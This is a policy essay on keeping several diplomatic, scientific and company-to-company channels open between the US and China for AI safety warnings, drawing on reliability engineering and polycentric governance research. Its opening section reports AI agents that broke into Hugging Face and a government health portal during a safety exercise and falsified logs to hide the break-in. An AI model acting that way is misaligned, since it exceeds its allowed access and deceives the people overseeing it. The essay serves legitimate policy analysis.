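# Redundant and polycentric channels for AI safety contact between rival states

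## What the channels are and why rivals might want several

Governments in a dispute often punish each other by breaking off talks, sometimes on matters unrelated to the dispute. In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its territory. Beijing responded by breaking off direct talks between the Chinese and American militaries. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping did not agree to restart them until a summit in Woodside, California, in November 2023, according to KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI*, a report on unofficial diplomacy between the two countries.

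A serious accident with artificial intelligence could fall into a gap like that. In July 2026, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) built on models from the US company OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models, and falsified logs to hide it. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* describes the break-in and adds that Australia later reported that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Neither victim had much reason to suspect an American attack. If the agents had broken into a Chinese hospital network instead, officials in Beijing would have had to judge within hours whether it was an accident or an attack, and the obvious way to find out would have been to ask the US government.

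A channel is a recurring route by which people in rival states exchange information on a subject, with known participants on both sides. One way to keep rival states in contact is to maintain separate channels between their governments, companies and scientists, so that if one breaks down, the others still work. Engineers call this redundancy, which here means having more channels than the two sides need when everything works. The main case is the United States and China, whose companies make the most powerful AI models. Extra channels are worth maintaining only if they keep working when the official one fails and can then carry something useful.

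### Who sits in the room

Diplomats sort channels mainly by whether the participants speak for their governments. Track 1 means official talks between governments. The first US-Chinese meeting devoted to AI, in Switzerland in 2024, was Track 1, and it went badly. Four attendees told the Los Angeles Times (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026) that the Chinese side treated American worries about runaway AI as close to theoretical and turned the conversation to US export controls. The effort lapsed under the next administration, until alarm at a powerful new American model revived it in the spring of 2026. That September the two governments agreed to set up an incident channel, an official line for warning each other of a serious AI incident.

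Track 2 means talks between people outside government, such as scholars, scientists and former officials. The name comes from the American diplomat Joseph Montville. It first appeared in print in 1981, in "Foreign Policy According to Freud", an article he wrote with the psychiatrist William Davidson for *Foreign Policy*. Track Two, an institute for citizen diplomacy, traces the phrase to a 1980 gathering on Soviet-American relations at the Esalen Institute in California. The practice is older, and CIPS's *Track Two Diplomacy at Sixty* traces it to John Burton's workshops, where the parties to a border dispute between Malaysia, Indonesia and Singapore worked out their own proposals with a facilitator's help.

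The 1981 article defined Track 2 as "unofficial, non-structured interaction" and based it on the hope that adversaries respond to good will. Montville's later retrospective, *Track Two Diplomacy*, quotes his 1987 essay, which warned that the unofficial track is "in no way a substitute" for the official one. He was thinking of peoples with a history of killing each other, as in Northern Ireland, and much of his method concerned grief and public opinion. The AI dialogues still use private meetings, but without most of the psychology. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* describes one in which American and Chinese participants agreed that humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. They also found that they needed a shared glossary of AI terms to be sure what the other side meant.

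Track 1.5 talks fall between the two. They are unofficial, but some serving officials take part, usually in a personal capacity. In *Topics for track IIs*, Guest and Williams (2024) treat Track 1.5 as closely related to Track 2 and expect much of the same advice to apply. The scientific exchange on AI safety that Singapore hosted in May 2026 was close to a Track 1.5 meeting. It drew more than 100 people from 13 countries. Contributors to its report, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann et al., 2026), include staff of the British, Japanese and Korean government AI institutes and of a think tank under China's industry ministry. All contributed as individuals. No American official is listed, so the exchange was lopsided as a link between Washington and Beijing.

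A back channel is a private, usually secret line between people whom leaders trust to carry messages outside regular diplomacy. These people may or may not hold office, but a leader must back them and be able to deny doing so. One well-known example, the contacts that produced the 1993 Oslo Accords between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization, also shows how a channel can change type. Montville recounts that these contacts began with a Norwegian scholar's unofficial initiative and ended as full negotiations between the two leaderships.

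Lab-to-lab contact, meaning direct contact between technical staff at laboratories or AI companies in rival states, is the hardest channel to illustrate. The nearest public example is again the Singapore report, whose contributors include employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and of Alibaba, Huawei, ByteDance and Ant Group. They commented on a common research agenda under a neutral host, which falls short of a channel that lets an engineer at one company call an engineer at another about a misbehaving model. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* also lists the absence of the private sector as one of the weaknesses of the official plans.

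### What a channel can be for

A channel on AI safety can do at least five different jobs, and they make different demands.

| Job | Speed | Secrecy | Authority the speaker needs | Channel that suits it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning of an incident | Minutes to hours | Confidential at first | High, since the listener must believe it at once | Incident channel between governments |
| Clarifying intent | Hours to days | High | Highest, since only those who decide can say what they meant | Track 1 or a back channel |
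| Comparing test methods | Months | Mixed: procedures can be public, some test content cannot | Moderate | Testing institutes, lab-to-lab contact, Track 1.5 |
| Exchanging safety research | Months to years | Low | None | Scientific conferences and joint papers |
| Floating proposals | Weeks to months | High, and deniable | Low, but with access to those who decide | Track 2 or Track 1.5 |

A channel has authority to the extent that what people say in it commits decision-makers or reliably reports their views. A warning depends on this authority and on considerable preparation at home. Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling the other side, and probably assign technical staff to the task. He suggests unauthorised access by an autonomous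 agent as a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on incidents that do grave physical or economic damage, such as an AI system accidentally attacking a hospital's computers and forcing it to close. His colleague Melanie Sisson adds that anything touching nuclear command should reach both leaders quickly. The channel's purpose would then change from warning to clarifying intent, which a technician could not do.

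Comparing test methods is slower and duller, and it needs people who have run the tests. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Washington expects to exchange with Beijing practices for evaluating advanced models before release. The Russian state agency Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported the remark, and Report's *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026) gives the same account from the official text of the speech.

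Floating a proposal calls for almost the opposite of a hotline, because a minister who suggests a concession has already partly committed to it. Sarah Beran, the White House's senior China official after the Pelosi visit, told KPBS that her side got around this by using Track 2 meetings to air ideas about the level at which military talks might resume and the topics they might cover. It then took those ideas back into formal channels and negotiated there.

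So one channel often cannot replace another. A yearly conference of scientists cannot pass on a warning in the middle of the night, and a hotline is useless for a six-month argument about how to detect a model that hides its abilities. Even inside governments, the right people are scattered. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that in both Washington and Beijing, the officials who know most about testing AI models tend to lack political authority, while those with authority lack the expertise. It lists some nine US agencies and offices with a stake in the matter, none of which is clearly responsible for model evaluation, release decisions or talks with China.

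The two sides also cannot improvise the faster channels once they need them. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren call for a standing mechanism to be in place before any crisis. Their model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the U.S. and Chinese militaries discuss safety at sea. In their reading of the record, Washington and Beijing can sustain such talks when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides benefit in practical ways.

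### The simple case for several, and two objections

The simplest argument for several channels is that suspending one does not automatically suspend the rest. A foreign ministry can cancel official talks with a phone call, but keeping professors home from a conference takes a separate decision, and stopping two researchers from finishing a paper takes another. How much this helps depends on whether the channels fail for different reasons, since a single order or scandal might close them all.

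Some evidence suggests that the levels move separately. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) found in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American researchers and kept that place, including on AI safety papers. The American and Chinese governments held their first dedicated AI talks only in 2024. Most American safety papers have no foreign co-author, though, and joint papers don't convey warnings. Still, the figures support the view that scientists can have working relations when their governments barely do. Official talks are also fragile. Kimmel, a former US diplomat, writes in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that past efforts turned into airings of grievances or broke down over unrelated issues.

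Officials have long objected that unofficial talks send contradictory messages. In *Foreword for Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice*, Shultz recalls that as US Secretary of State he more than once had his staff tell a foreign government that Washington had nothing to do with some Track 2 initiative. After leaving office he joined such talks and came to value them, because they cover subjects that officials cannot discuss and do so "without committing anyone to anything". He still objected to projects that overstepped their role, which in his experience did damage.

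The second objection is that the people talking decide nothing, which follows from the same freedom from commitment that Shultz came to like. Scott Kennedy, who takes part in a US-Chinese economic dialogue that includes AI, told KPBS that Track 2 can gain time and lay groundwork but needs some support from both governments to work. He said it cannot make up for a lack of leadership.

The two objections rarely apply equally to the same dialogue. Participants who are closer to power are more useful, but a foreign government can more easily mistake their views for official positions. That risk differs between the United States and China. In *International AI safety dialogues*, Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) expect participants from Chinese institutions to have closer government ties, on average, than American participants. An American may therefore mistake a Chinese participant's private opinion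 for a semi-official signal, or dismiss a sincere view as the party line.

### What a rival can safely learn

Using several channels also creates more places where information can leak. Guest and Williams distinguish proliferation, which spreads knowledge of how to build more capable systems, from unintended capabilities disclosure, which reveals how capable one side's systems already are. A rival could use knowledge of those capabilities to find weak points or to judge when it can safely be bold.

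Safety research can also improve a model's capabilities. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, makes the model easier to steer away from harmful output, but it also makes the model a better product. Teaching a rival to do it well is therefore partly teaching it to build more capable models.

Bucknall and colleagues compared four areas of technical work and judged two of them, verification and protocols, easier for rivals to share. Verification means checking claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power a training run used. Protocols are written procedures and standards, such as a common definition of an AI incident. These are easier to share because verification mostly confirms what one party has already claimed, and protocols record what both already know. Both still carry risks. Inspectors in a data centre may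 see its security arrangements, and a partner could plant a hidden flaw in a jointly built checking tool. Developing such tools in the open and rewarding anyone who finds a flaw would lower the second risk.

They rate shared infrastructure and evaluations as harder. Computing power lent for safety experiments can be used for other purposes. Testing for a model's most dangerous abilities requires drawing out its best performance, and the techniques that do this improve the model for anyone who uses them. One such technique, asking early language models to "think step by step", raised their scores on many tasks. A test for a dangerous ability also gives developers who want that ability a way to measure their progress.

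Bessent's exchange of testing practices therefore covers both material that is safe to share and material that is not. A rival gains little from hearing about procedures, such as when to test, who checks the results and what should follow a failure. Detailed methods for measuring skill at cyberattacks are unsafe to share. Guest and Williams would share technical detail in one further area, tests for abilities that could help a misaligned system evade human oversight, presumably because no government wants a system with those abilities.

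Sharing of this sort can also benefit the side that shares. Bucknall and colleagues note that in the early 1960s the United States explained to the Soviet Union the basic design of Permissive Action Links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. The early versions were simple enough to describe without revealing weapons secrets, and Americans were safer if Soviet bombs could not be set off by mistake. Casper and Mindermann compare AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for sales but cooperate on aviation safety. Chinese proposals overlap with these lists. *China US launch AI dialogue*, a collection of Chinese commentary, cites Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, who proposes exchanging incident reports, evaluation methods and the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). She would require the exchange to be reciprocal, and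 China would not accept frameworks that the United States had defined alone.

Incident warning is the most urgent of the five jobs, but it can reveal sensitive information. A government that reports an escaped agent has to say something about what the agent did, which shows some of what its country's systems can do. Triolo thinks an incident channel could stay useful in tense periods, but that its durability would depend on how it protects sensitive information. If the two sides agree beforehand which facts a warning must contain, the sender can leave out the rest.

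## When a second channel adds reliability

Even after two governments agree on what a warning should contain, it still has to reach the other capital. Engineers and public administration scholars have long studied how much spare parts and duplicate offices improve reliability. Their results apply only partly to diplomatic channels, because people can close a channel deliberately, whereas engine failures are accidental.

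### Landau's case for duplication

Political scientist Martin Landau's 1969 article "Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap" opens with a flight he took on which the rudder malfunctioned. The pilot landed safely and later told Landau that he had compensated with other features of the aircraft. Landau concluded that redundancy makes an airliner both reliable and adaptable. Administrative reformers, by contrast, wanted public agencies to give each office one task, with no overlap.

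Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022), an essay on military procurement that quotes Landau at length, shows how demanding that ideal is. A process with 100 steps, each 99% reliable, succeeds only 36.6% of the time if a failure at any step ruins the result.

The remedy that impressed Landau came from the mathematician John von Neumann, who was trying to build a computer out of thousands of unreliable vacuum tubes. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) describes his proposal, published in 1956, to feed the same data to several identical machines and accept the majority answer. A system built this way can be more reliable than any of its parts, and it can also be affordable, since in Landau's words it takes "only arithmetic increases in redundancy to yield geometric increases in reliability".

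Let p be the probability that a channel is shut, or fails to deliver, when someone needs it. If n channels fail independently, the probability that all of them fail is pⁿ. Suppose p is 0.3, the value for a channel that is closed for fifteen months in every fifty. One channel then fails 30% of the time, two fail together 9% of the time, and four fail together 0.8% of the time. Most of the gain comes early, since the second channel removes 21 percentage points of risk and the fourth removes fewer than two. This value of p and the inputs below are illustrative, not estimates for the United States and China.

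In a passage reprinted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021), Landau also wrote that an organisation with only the "absolutely minimal number of parts" could not detect its own errors. A government with a single line to its rival has the same problem when a strange message arrives, because it has nothing to compare the message with.

Jonathan Bendor extended the argument in *Parallel Systems* (1985), which combines formal theory with studies of overlapping public transport agencies in American cities. A second channel adds reliability as long as it has some chance of working after the first has failed, even if the two are not fully independent.

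A count of redundant channels should include only those that can do the job at hand. Of a hotline, an embassy contact, a yearly scientific conference and a think-tank dialogue, perhaps only the first two could carry an urgent warning. If each channel independently has a 30% chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 9%, more than ten times the 0.8% you would get by counting all four.

The benefit of extra channels is also limited because a warning depends on several other steps. A company has to notice the incident and tell its government, officials have to decide to pass the news on, a channel has to carry it, and the recipient has to believe it. If each of these five steps works 90% of the time, the warning gets through 59% of the time. Even a channel that never failed would raise that only to 66%. Extra channels don't help if a company keeps an incident to itself, which is why Paul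 Triolo put domestic reporting rules first among the things an incident channel would need.

### Failures with a shared cause

In June 1982 a British Airways Boeing 747 lost all four engines over the Indian Ocean. A 747 can fly fairly safely on one engine, and the industry had thought it so unlikely that all four would fail that it taught pilots to treat any sign of such a failure as a faulty instrument. Downer explains that a cloud of volcanic ash clogged every engine within minutes. The engines restarted once the aircraft had glided out of the cloud.

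Downer's other cases show that a shared cause of failure can be hard to spot. The DC-10 airliner had three hydraulic systems, each with its own pumps, fluid reservoirs and differently designed power sources. In 1989, the tail engine of a DC-10 exploded and flying metal cut all three systems. On the maiden flight of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996, the guidance computer received a number too large to handle and shut down. Control passed to an identical backup computer, which shut down a few milliseconds later for the same reason.

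Engineers often deal with this problem through the beta-factor model, which splits failures into those that strike one component and those that strike all of them at once. Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat describe it as the de facto choice for such calculations, because the safety standard IEC 61508 considers it. Let b be the share of failures whose cause is common to all channels. The probability of losing every channel is then roughly

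bp + ((1 − b)p)ⁿ

The first term is the chance that a common cause closes every channel. The second is the chance that all the channels fail for separate reasons. Only the second shrinks as n grows, so adding channels cannot bring the total below bp.

| Share of failures common to all channels | 1 channel | 2 channels | 3 channels | 4 channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 9% | 2.7% | 0.8% |
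| One in ten | 30% | 10.3% | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Half | 30% | 17.3% | 15.3% | 15.1% |
| Eight in ten | 30% | 24.4% | 24.0% | 24.0% |

If channels share half their failures, four fail together about 15% of the time and two about 17%, so the third and fourth add almost no reliability. Two channels that share only a tenth of their failures are more reliable than four that share half. So a government whose two channels depend on the same ministry's permission would gain more from replacing one with a channel that ministry does not control than from adding two more of the same kind.

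The model is crude because it assumes that a common cause closes every channel, whereas a real dispute might close the military talks and the ministers' meetings but leave a scientific conference unaffected. It also treats b as known. Engineers can estimate b for aircraft parts by running two components together and counting joint failures, but the record of suspended talks is much thinner, and each case has its own politics.

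### Missed messages and false ones

Besides going silent, the only failure considered so far, a channel can carry a message that is false or that the sender had no authority to send. Adding channels makes such messages more likely.

Heimann (1993), in *Understanding the Challenger Disaster*, extended Landau's work to ask how far NASA's organisation contributed to the loss of the shuttle in 1986. NASA can make two opposite mistakes: launching a shuttle that is unsafe, or holding back one that is safe. If several offices must each approve a launch, any of them can stop a dangerous one, but needless delays become more common. If approval from any single office is enough, needless delays become rare, but dangerous launches become more common. Adding offices therefore makes an agency more reliable against one error or the other, depending on whether every office must approve or only one.

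When any one of several channels can alert the other capital on its own, they work like the second arrangement. Suppose each channel has a 5% chance of carrying a false or unauthorised message in a given month. The chance that at least one of four does so is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%. The receiving government can reduce this risk by acting only when two channels agree. The chance of a false alarm then falls to 1.4%, but a true warning needs two working channels. If each channel independently has a probability p = 0.3 of being down, at least three of the four will be down 8.4% of the time, and the government will not act on a true warning.

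| When the receiving government acts | Acts on a false message | Misses a true warning |
|---|---|---|
| On its only channel | 5% | 30% |
| On any one of four | 18.5% | 0.8% |
| When two of four agree | 1.4% | 8.4% |
| When three of four agree | 0.05% | 34.8% |
| When all four agree | under 0.001% | 76.0% |

Acting only when two of four channels agree produces fewer false alarms and fewer missed warnings than relying on a single channel, which is von Neumann's result on a small scale. Choosing between one of four and two of four is harder and depends on how often real incidents happen. If ten real incidents occurred in a hundred months, a government that acted on any single message would be misled in about 18 of those months and would miss a true warning less than once in a thousand months. One that waited for two messages would be misled once or twice and would miss nearly one of the ten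 incidents. At that rate, waiting is better unless a missed warning does more than about twenty times the harm of a false one. Missing a warning about an AI system loose in a hospital network could well be that much worse, but with a rumour that a rival has a secret military model, acting wrongly might be the greater danger.

Independence also matters here. If half of the failures in delivery have a common cause, the two-channel rule misses about 16% of true warnings, hardly more than the 15% missed when one message is enough. But false messages can also share a source, and if half of them do, the rule lets through 2.9%, double the earlier figure. Innocent errors in separate channels would rarely match in content, so agreement is good evidence against a garbled translation. It is poor evidence against a planted story, because whoever planted it would take care to use more than one channel.

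Channels also differ in authority, so counting how many agree makes less sense than it did for von Neumann's identical machines. A message through an official incident channel has authority that a professor's remark lacks, and it would be foolish to ignore the official message because no professor had confirmed it. A receiving government can set different thresholds for different responses. One message of any kind justifies a question to the other side, while shutting down a network or alerting forces requires either confirmation or an official sender.

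Someone has to apply these rules, and that person usually has no backup. Downer points out that redundant machinery needs further machinery to decide which component has failed, and that duplicating the decider only creates the need for another decider above it. In January 1989, a British Midland Boeing 737 lost one engine, and it crashed near Kegworth in England after the crew shut down the working one. Downer also cites Scott Sagan's research on American missile warning, which found that false signals from safety devices and backup systems had nearly set off nuclear wars. A government with five channels to its rival needs an office that monitors all five, and that office can misjudge what it sees.

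### Why extra guards may protect less

People, unlike aircraft parts, may become less careful when they know they have a backup. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American experts urged Congress to post more guards at nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that more guards could increase the danger and described three ways this might happen.

Adding guards can weaken security through common-mode error, because any new guard could be an accomplice of the attackers and one insider may be able to defeat the whole force. It can also lead to shirking, since a guard who knows that others are on duty may leave the hard work to them. Managers who feel well protected may also overcompensate by taking risks they would otherwise have avoided.

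Matthew Bunn, a specialist in nuclear security, laid out the numbers behind the shirking argument in a published reply. In Sagan's example, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If one successful guard is enough to stop an attack, two guards stop 84% of attacks, four stop 76%, and six stop none, because each guard's effectiveness has fallen to zero. If channels start out 70% reliable and lose reliability at the same rate, at least one of the four works 68% of the time when four are in use, slightly less often than a single channel would alone.

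Those results depend heavily on the rule of subtraction, as Bunn (2004) showed in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* by replacing it with multiplication. If each new guard multiplies the others' effectiveness by 0.85, the force becomes far more effective than Sagan's version ever does, then declines slowly without collapsing. With a multiplier of 0.95, it climbs to nearly 100% and stays there. Bunn thought multiplication more plausible because many sites employ large guard forces, and their managers evidently don't believe that a sixth guard makes the other five worthless. There were no public data on the real strength of the effect. He also noted that Sagan had offered a warning but had never recommended against more guards.

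Adding guards can also improve security. Guards at some American nuclear plants told interviewers that they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they expected to be outgunned. A larger force might persuade them to stay. Extra people also make it possible to require two at every critical task, as the handlers of nuclear weapons do, so that no insider performs one alone. And one traitor among five guards may decide a fight against three attackers, while one among twenty probably would not.

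Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, tested Sagan's three mechanisms in a computer simulation of a simple security system. The results supported two of them. Common-mode errors could make a larger force less secure than a smaller one, and shirking wasted effort and made the common-mode problem worse. Overcompensation did not make the system backfire. These results depend on the simulation's assumptions, but they give some reason to worry more about shared weaknesses than about shirking.

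The same mechanisms could operate among channels. A scientist who hears at a workshop that a foreign model has begun to evade its testers may assume that the official channel has already reported it, while an official may assume that the scientists would have spoken up. Exposing a participant who reports to an intelligence service, the counterpart of the insider, might discredit every dialogue that person attended. Bunn adds that guard forces that expand quickly may overwork their existing staff and lower their hiring standards. Dialogues on AI draw on a small pool of people who understand both the technology and the rival government. If the same thirty people staff four channels, they are likely to be tired, and the channels are less separate than they appear.

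The remedies for guards also apply here. People shirk when they can doubt whose job it is to report. Requiring anyone who learns of a serious incident to report it, even if others may have done so, removes much of that excuse. Reports will then overlap, which is the kind of duplication Landau defended.

### Suspension as a decision

The political scientist Michael Ting found a deeper gap in the older theory, which took the behaviour of agencies as given. In Ting (2003), *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, a political leader chooses how many agencies should handle a task, and the agencies then choose how hard to work and which policy to pursue. Their goals may be quite different from the leader's. A think tank that runs a dialogue also has its own interests, such as funding and access, and may prefer a harmless meeting that will happen again next year to a useful one that offends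 its hosts.

A channel between rivals is even harder to keep open, because either leader can close it alone. If each side independently suspends it about a sixth of the time, it will be closed about 30% of the time.

Above all, governments suspend talks on purpose, and their decision depends partly on which other channels are open, whereas an aircraft engine fails at the same rate whether or not there is a second one. A government that breaks off talks as a punishment may also close a spare channel that would weaken the punishment. Or the spare may make suspension seem less serious, so that both governments resort to it more often, which is a diplomatic version of Sagan's overcompensation. This effect would have to be strong to cancel the benefit of redundancy. If a single channel has a 30% chance of failing (p = 0.3), adding a second independent channel becomes worthless only if it raises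 the failure rate of each to 55%, since 0.55 squared is about 0.3. With four channels, the rate would have to reach 74%. Some increase in casual suspensions is therefore tolerable, provided the channels fail independently.

A government may also deliberately leave a quieter channel open so that it can show anger in public without losing contact. Sarah Beran's use of unofficial meetings while military talks were cut off fits this pattern. The loss of one channel made another more useful, much as Landau's pilot got more out of the rest of the aircraft once the rudder was impaired. When a government protects one channel while cutting another, the two fail together less often than the formula for independent failures predicts.

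Which of these tendencies is stronger probably depends on the dispute. Bunn objected to treating the effectiveness of guards as one fixed percentage, since a force that easily beats three attackers may lose to ten. American nuclear regulators therefore specify the numbers and capabilities of the attackers that each site must be able to defeat. Channels also need to be assessed against specific conditions, because an average failure rate hides the worst case. Suppose that each channel fails 10% of the time in ordinary conditions and 90% of the time in a grave crisis, and that a quarter of all warnings are needed during a crisis. The average is still 30%. Even if the channels fail independently within each condition, two fail together 21% of the time and four about 16%, compared with 9% and 0.8% under the simple formula. Almost all of those failures occur in the crisis, when misreading an AI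 accident would also do the most damage.

Bunn sought to resolve the theoretical argument by collecting data from exercises in which mock attackers try to break into a plant. Practice messages could provide similar data on channels, and they would catch the faults that build up in a backup nobody uses. Downer gives the example of the Boeing 737's rudder control, which had a second slide so rarely needed that it could have broken without anyone noticing. Similarly, a backup channel's emergency contact may have changed jobs two years ago without anyone noticing. But exercises are limited because the participants know they are only tests, as Bunn acknowledged for guards. A prompt reply to a practice message shows that the line works and that someone is there to answer it. It does not show whether the other government would decide to answer in the week after a naval collision, which is a political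 decision.

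## Polycentric governance and its limits between rival states

Spare channels add little if one ministry can close them all, so someone else must control some of them. Polycentric governance has several decision-making centres that are formally independent and take one another into account. Its supporters claim that it encourages experiment and learning, lets the centres adjust to one another, and keeps working when one centre fails. They developed these claims by studying cities, fisheries and water supplies, usually inside one country with its own courts.

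### From Los Angeles to the climate

The philosopher Michael Polanyi used the term "polycentric" in 1951 for a society whose members pursue their own aims within general rules. Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren applied it to American cities in *The Organization of Government in Metropolitan Areas* (1961). Reformers complained that areas with many cities, counties and special districts had "too many governments and not enough government", and wanted to replace them with one large authority. Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren replied that separate governments could form a workable system if they competed, made contracts, cooperated or took their disputes to some central body.

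Los Angeles County showed how polycentric governance could work. After Lakewood became a city in 1954, it and other new cities bought services from the county. The county set a price for one police car on continuous patrol, and cities chose how many of these units to buy. They could also hire private firms for jobs such as street sweeping, or do the work themselves.

Water caused more trouble, because cities were pumping from the same underground basins. State courts settled the disputes but could not produce more water. The cities therefore negotiated a joint aqueduct from the Colorado River, using the League of California Cities as a neutral forum. Such informal bargains worked only while nearly everyone agreed, because each official body had to ratify them.

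In *Polycentric systems for coping with collective action and global environmental change*, Elinor Ostrom (2010) recalls that she and her colleagues studied police forces and never found a large department that gave citizens better direct service than smaller ones in the same metropolitan area. When they then studied 80 metropolitan areas, they found many departments, but rarely two that provided the same service to the same people. These findings support having several independent departments but offer little support for having spare ones.

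Ostrom's 2010 article applied polycentric governance to climate change. The usual theory predicts that nobody will pay to cut emissions unless an outside authority forces everyone to. Ostrom objected that many small and medium-sized groups cooperate without one, and that cutting emissions often brings local benefits such as lower heating bills. A city can therefore try a policy without waiting for a treaty, and others can copy it if it works. Representatives of 18 large cities met in London in October 2005 and looked at the results of its charge on cars entering the centre. The cities' network later became part of C40, a group of cities on several continents that pledged to cut emissions.

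Ostrom did not regard polycentric systems as a panacea. She listed five problems: leakage, inconsistent policies, poor certification, gaming and free riding. Leakage occurs when an activity moves to a place with weaker rules. In one example of gaming, some chemical plants could earn almost twice as much from credits for destroying a waste gas as from selling the refrigerants they made.

### Independent centres and spare ones

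The claim that polycentric systems survive failure comes mainly from research on natural resources. If several bodies manage parts of a fishery under different rules, one bad rule need not ruin the whole fishery. This protection depends on the bodies making decisions independently, so two telephone lines to the same crisis office do not provide it. Even an independent channel may be unable to replace another. A university can decide for itself whether to meet its Chinese counterparts, but it cannot replace a foreign ministry's warning line.

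Polycentricity also differs from decentralisation, in which a centre delegates authority that it can take back. Legal independence does not guarantee a local body's autonomy, because a central government can still control it through money and reporting requirements. Nobody has established how much freedom the separate centres need.

Researchers on shared resources have identified other conditions under which polycentric systems tend to deliver what their supporters promise. The centres need to try different rules, meet often enough to learn from one another, and have ways to resolve conflicts and hold decision-makers to account. They also need some general rules in common. *Empirical research on polycentric governance* (2023), a review of the field, describes Elinor Ostrom's model as nested tiers that coordinate within a "shared overarching system of rules". Without these conditions, the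 centres may hinder one another. In China's Pearl River basin, the system adapted badly because competition for resources was intense and incentives to cooperate were weak.

### One institution or many

International relations scholars use a related concept, the regime complex. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) defines it as a network of three or more international regimes on one issue, whose memberships overlap and whose interactions can cause problems. A regime is a set of principles, rules and procedures around which states' expectations converge.

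In 2011, the political scientists Robert Keohane and David Victor described climate governance as a regime complex, a set of loosely linked institutions that falls between a single comprehensive regime and complete fragmentation. They argued that such institutions could adapt more easily to new conditions. The concept mainly covers institutions that states create, whereas Ostrom's centres also include cities, firms and families. It also implies less about how well the institutions work together, since they may obstruct one another.

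Cihon and colleagues asked whether one international body or several should govern AI, and looked for answers in the history of other agreements.

| Consideration | Which it favours | Historical example |
|---|---|---|
| Political power | One body | Environmental treaties avoided trade measures for fear of clashing with the World Trade Organization (WTO) |
| Cost of taking part | One body | Hundreds of environmental agreements multiplied travel and reporting |
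| Speed | Several | The Kyoto Protocol on climate took three years to negotiate and eight more to enter into force |
| Brittleness | Several | The International Labour Organization struggled to reform itself in the 1990s |
| Wide membership against strict rules | Several | Negotiators weakened the Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join |
| Freedom to choose a forum | Either | Rich states moved intellectual property disputes between UN bodies and then to the WTO |
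| Coordination | Either | The Montreal Protocol protected the ozone layer but encouraged the use of potent greenhouse gases |

Brittleness is the issue most relevant to spare channels. When one body handles many issues, its collapse does more damage and may discredit later attempts. A set of separate institutions would fail as badly only if all of them failed at once, which a common weakness could cause. Cihon and colleagues point to a possible weakness of this kind. Powerful actors have the resources to send representatives to every forum, so they may capture the whole set.

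The three researchers did not choose a side. They thought a well-designed central body could be useful, but that a bad one that nobody could replace would be worse than fragmentation. For now, they recommended watching whether the existing bodies contradict one another, work together and fill gaps.

More recent work on AI makes stronger claims for polycentric governance. According to *From Firms to Computation* (2025), overlapping jurisdictions find effective local rules sooner, and their many veto points make central manipulation harder. In channels between rival states, vetoes can also do harm, because an institution that can refuse to pass on propaganda can also refuse to hold a meeting.

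*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) applies lessons from American federalism to global AI governance and credits a polycentric structure with "resilience through redundancy". It cites Ostrom's 2010 article in support, but her argument there is mainly about experimentation, learning and trust, and her research on policing found little duplication.

In *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026), polycentric governance means spreading oversight across developers, the organisations that use AI, regulators and the public, so that it does not depend on one fragile layer. These layers mostly do different jobs. For example, public criticism may push a company to test a model properly, but the public cannot run the test.

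### What carries over to rivals

Ostrom and colleagues wrote in a footnote that their concept applied equally to the "regional administration of international affairs". But the claims made for polycentric systems don't all fit hostile states equally well.

Either government can experiment without the other's agreement. It can require its AI companies to report serious incidents, see how the rule works and revise it. The rule benefits the state that adopts it, even if the rival never receives a warning. A channel between the two governments lacks this advantage because it is useless until the other side responds.

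Learning is harder, because each side has to see the other's results. American and Chinese researchers can read each other's published safety papers without meeting, but the failures a rival could learn most from are often the ones a company or government wants to hide. Even the administrators of neighbouring American cities often negotiated their differences in secret, partly because an open conflict might have brought in a higher level of government.

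Cities that could not settle their disputes by agreement could go to court. Washington and Beijing have no common arbiter that could compel either to honour an agreement on AI. A neutral host such as Singapore can provide a place to meet, as the League of California Cities did, but it cannot enforce what the two states agree.

Rival states may be able to cooperate without a court. Ostrom argued that people often make sacrifices for a common benefit when they trust that most others are doing the same. That trust depends on a reputation for returning cooperation, which two governments could build by exchanging small, routine notices and answering them promptly. But most of her evidence came from small and medium-sized groups. Also, a reputation among scientists does not automatically extend to the ministries that supervise them.

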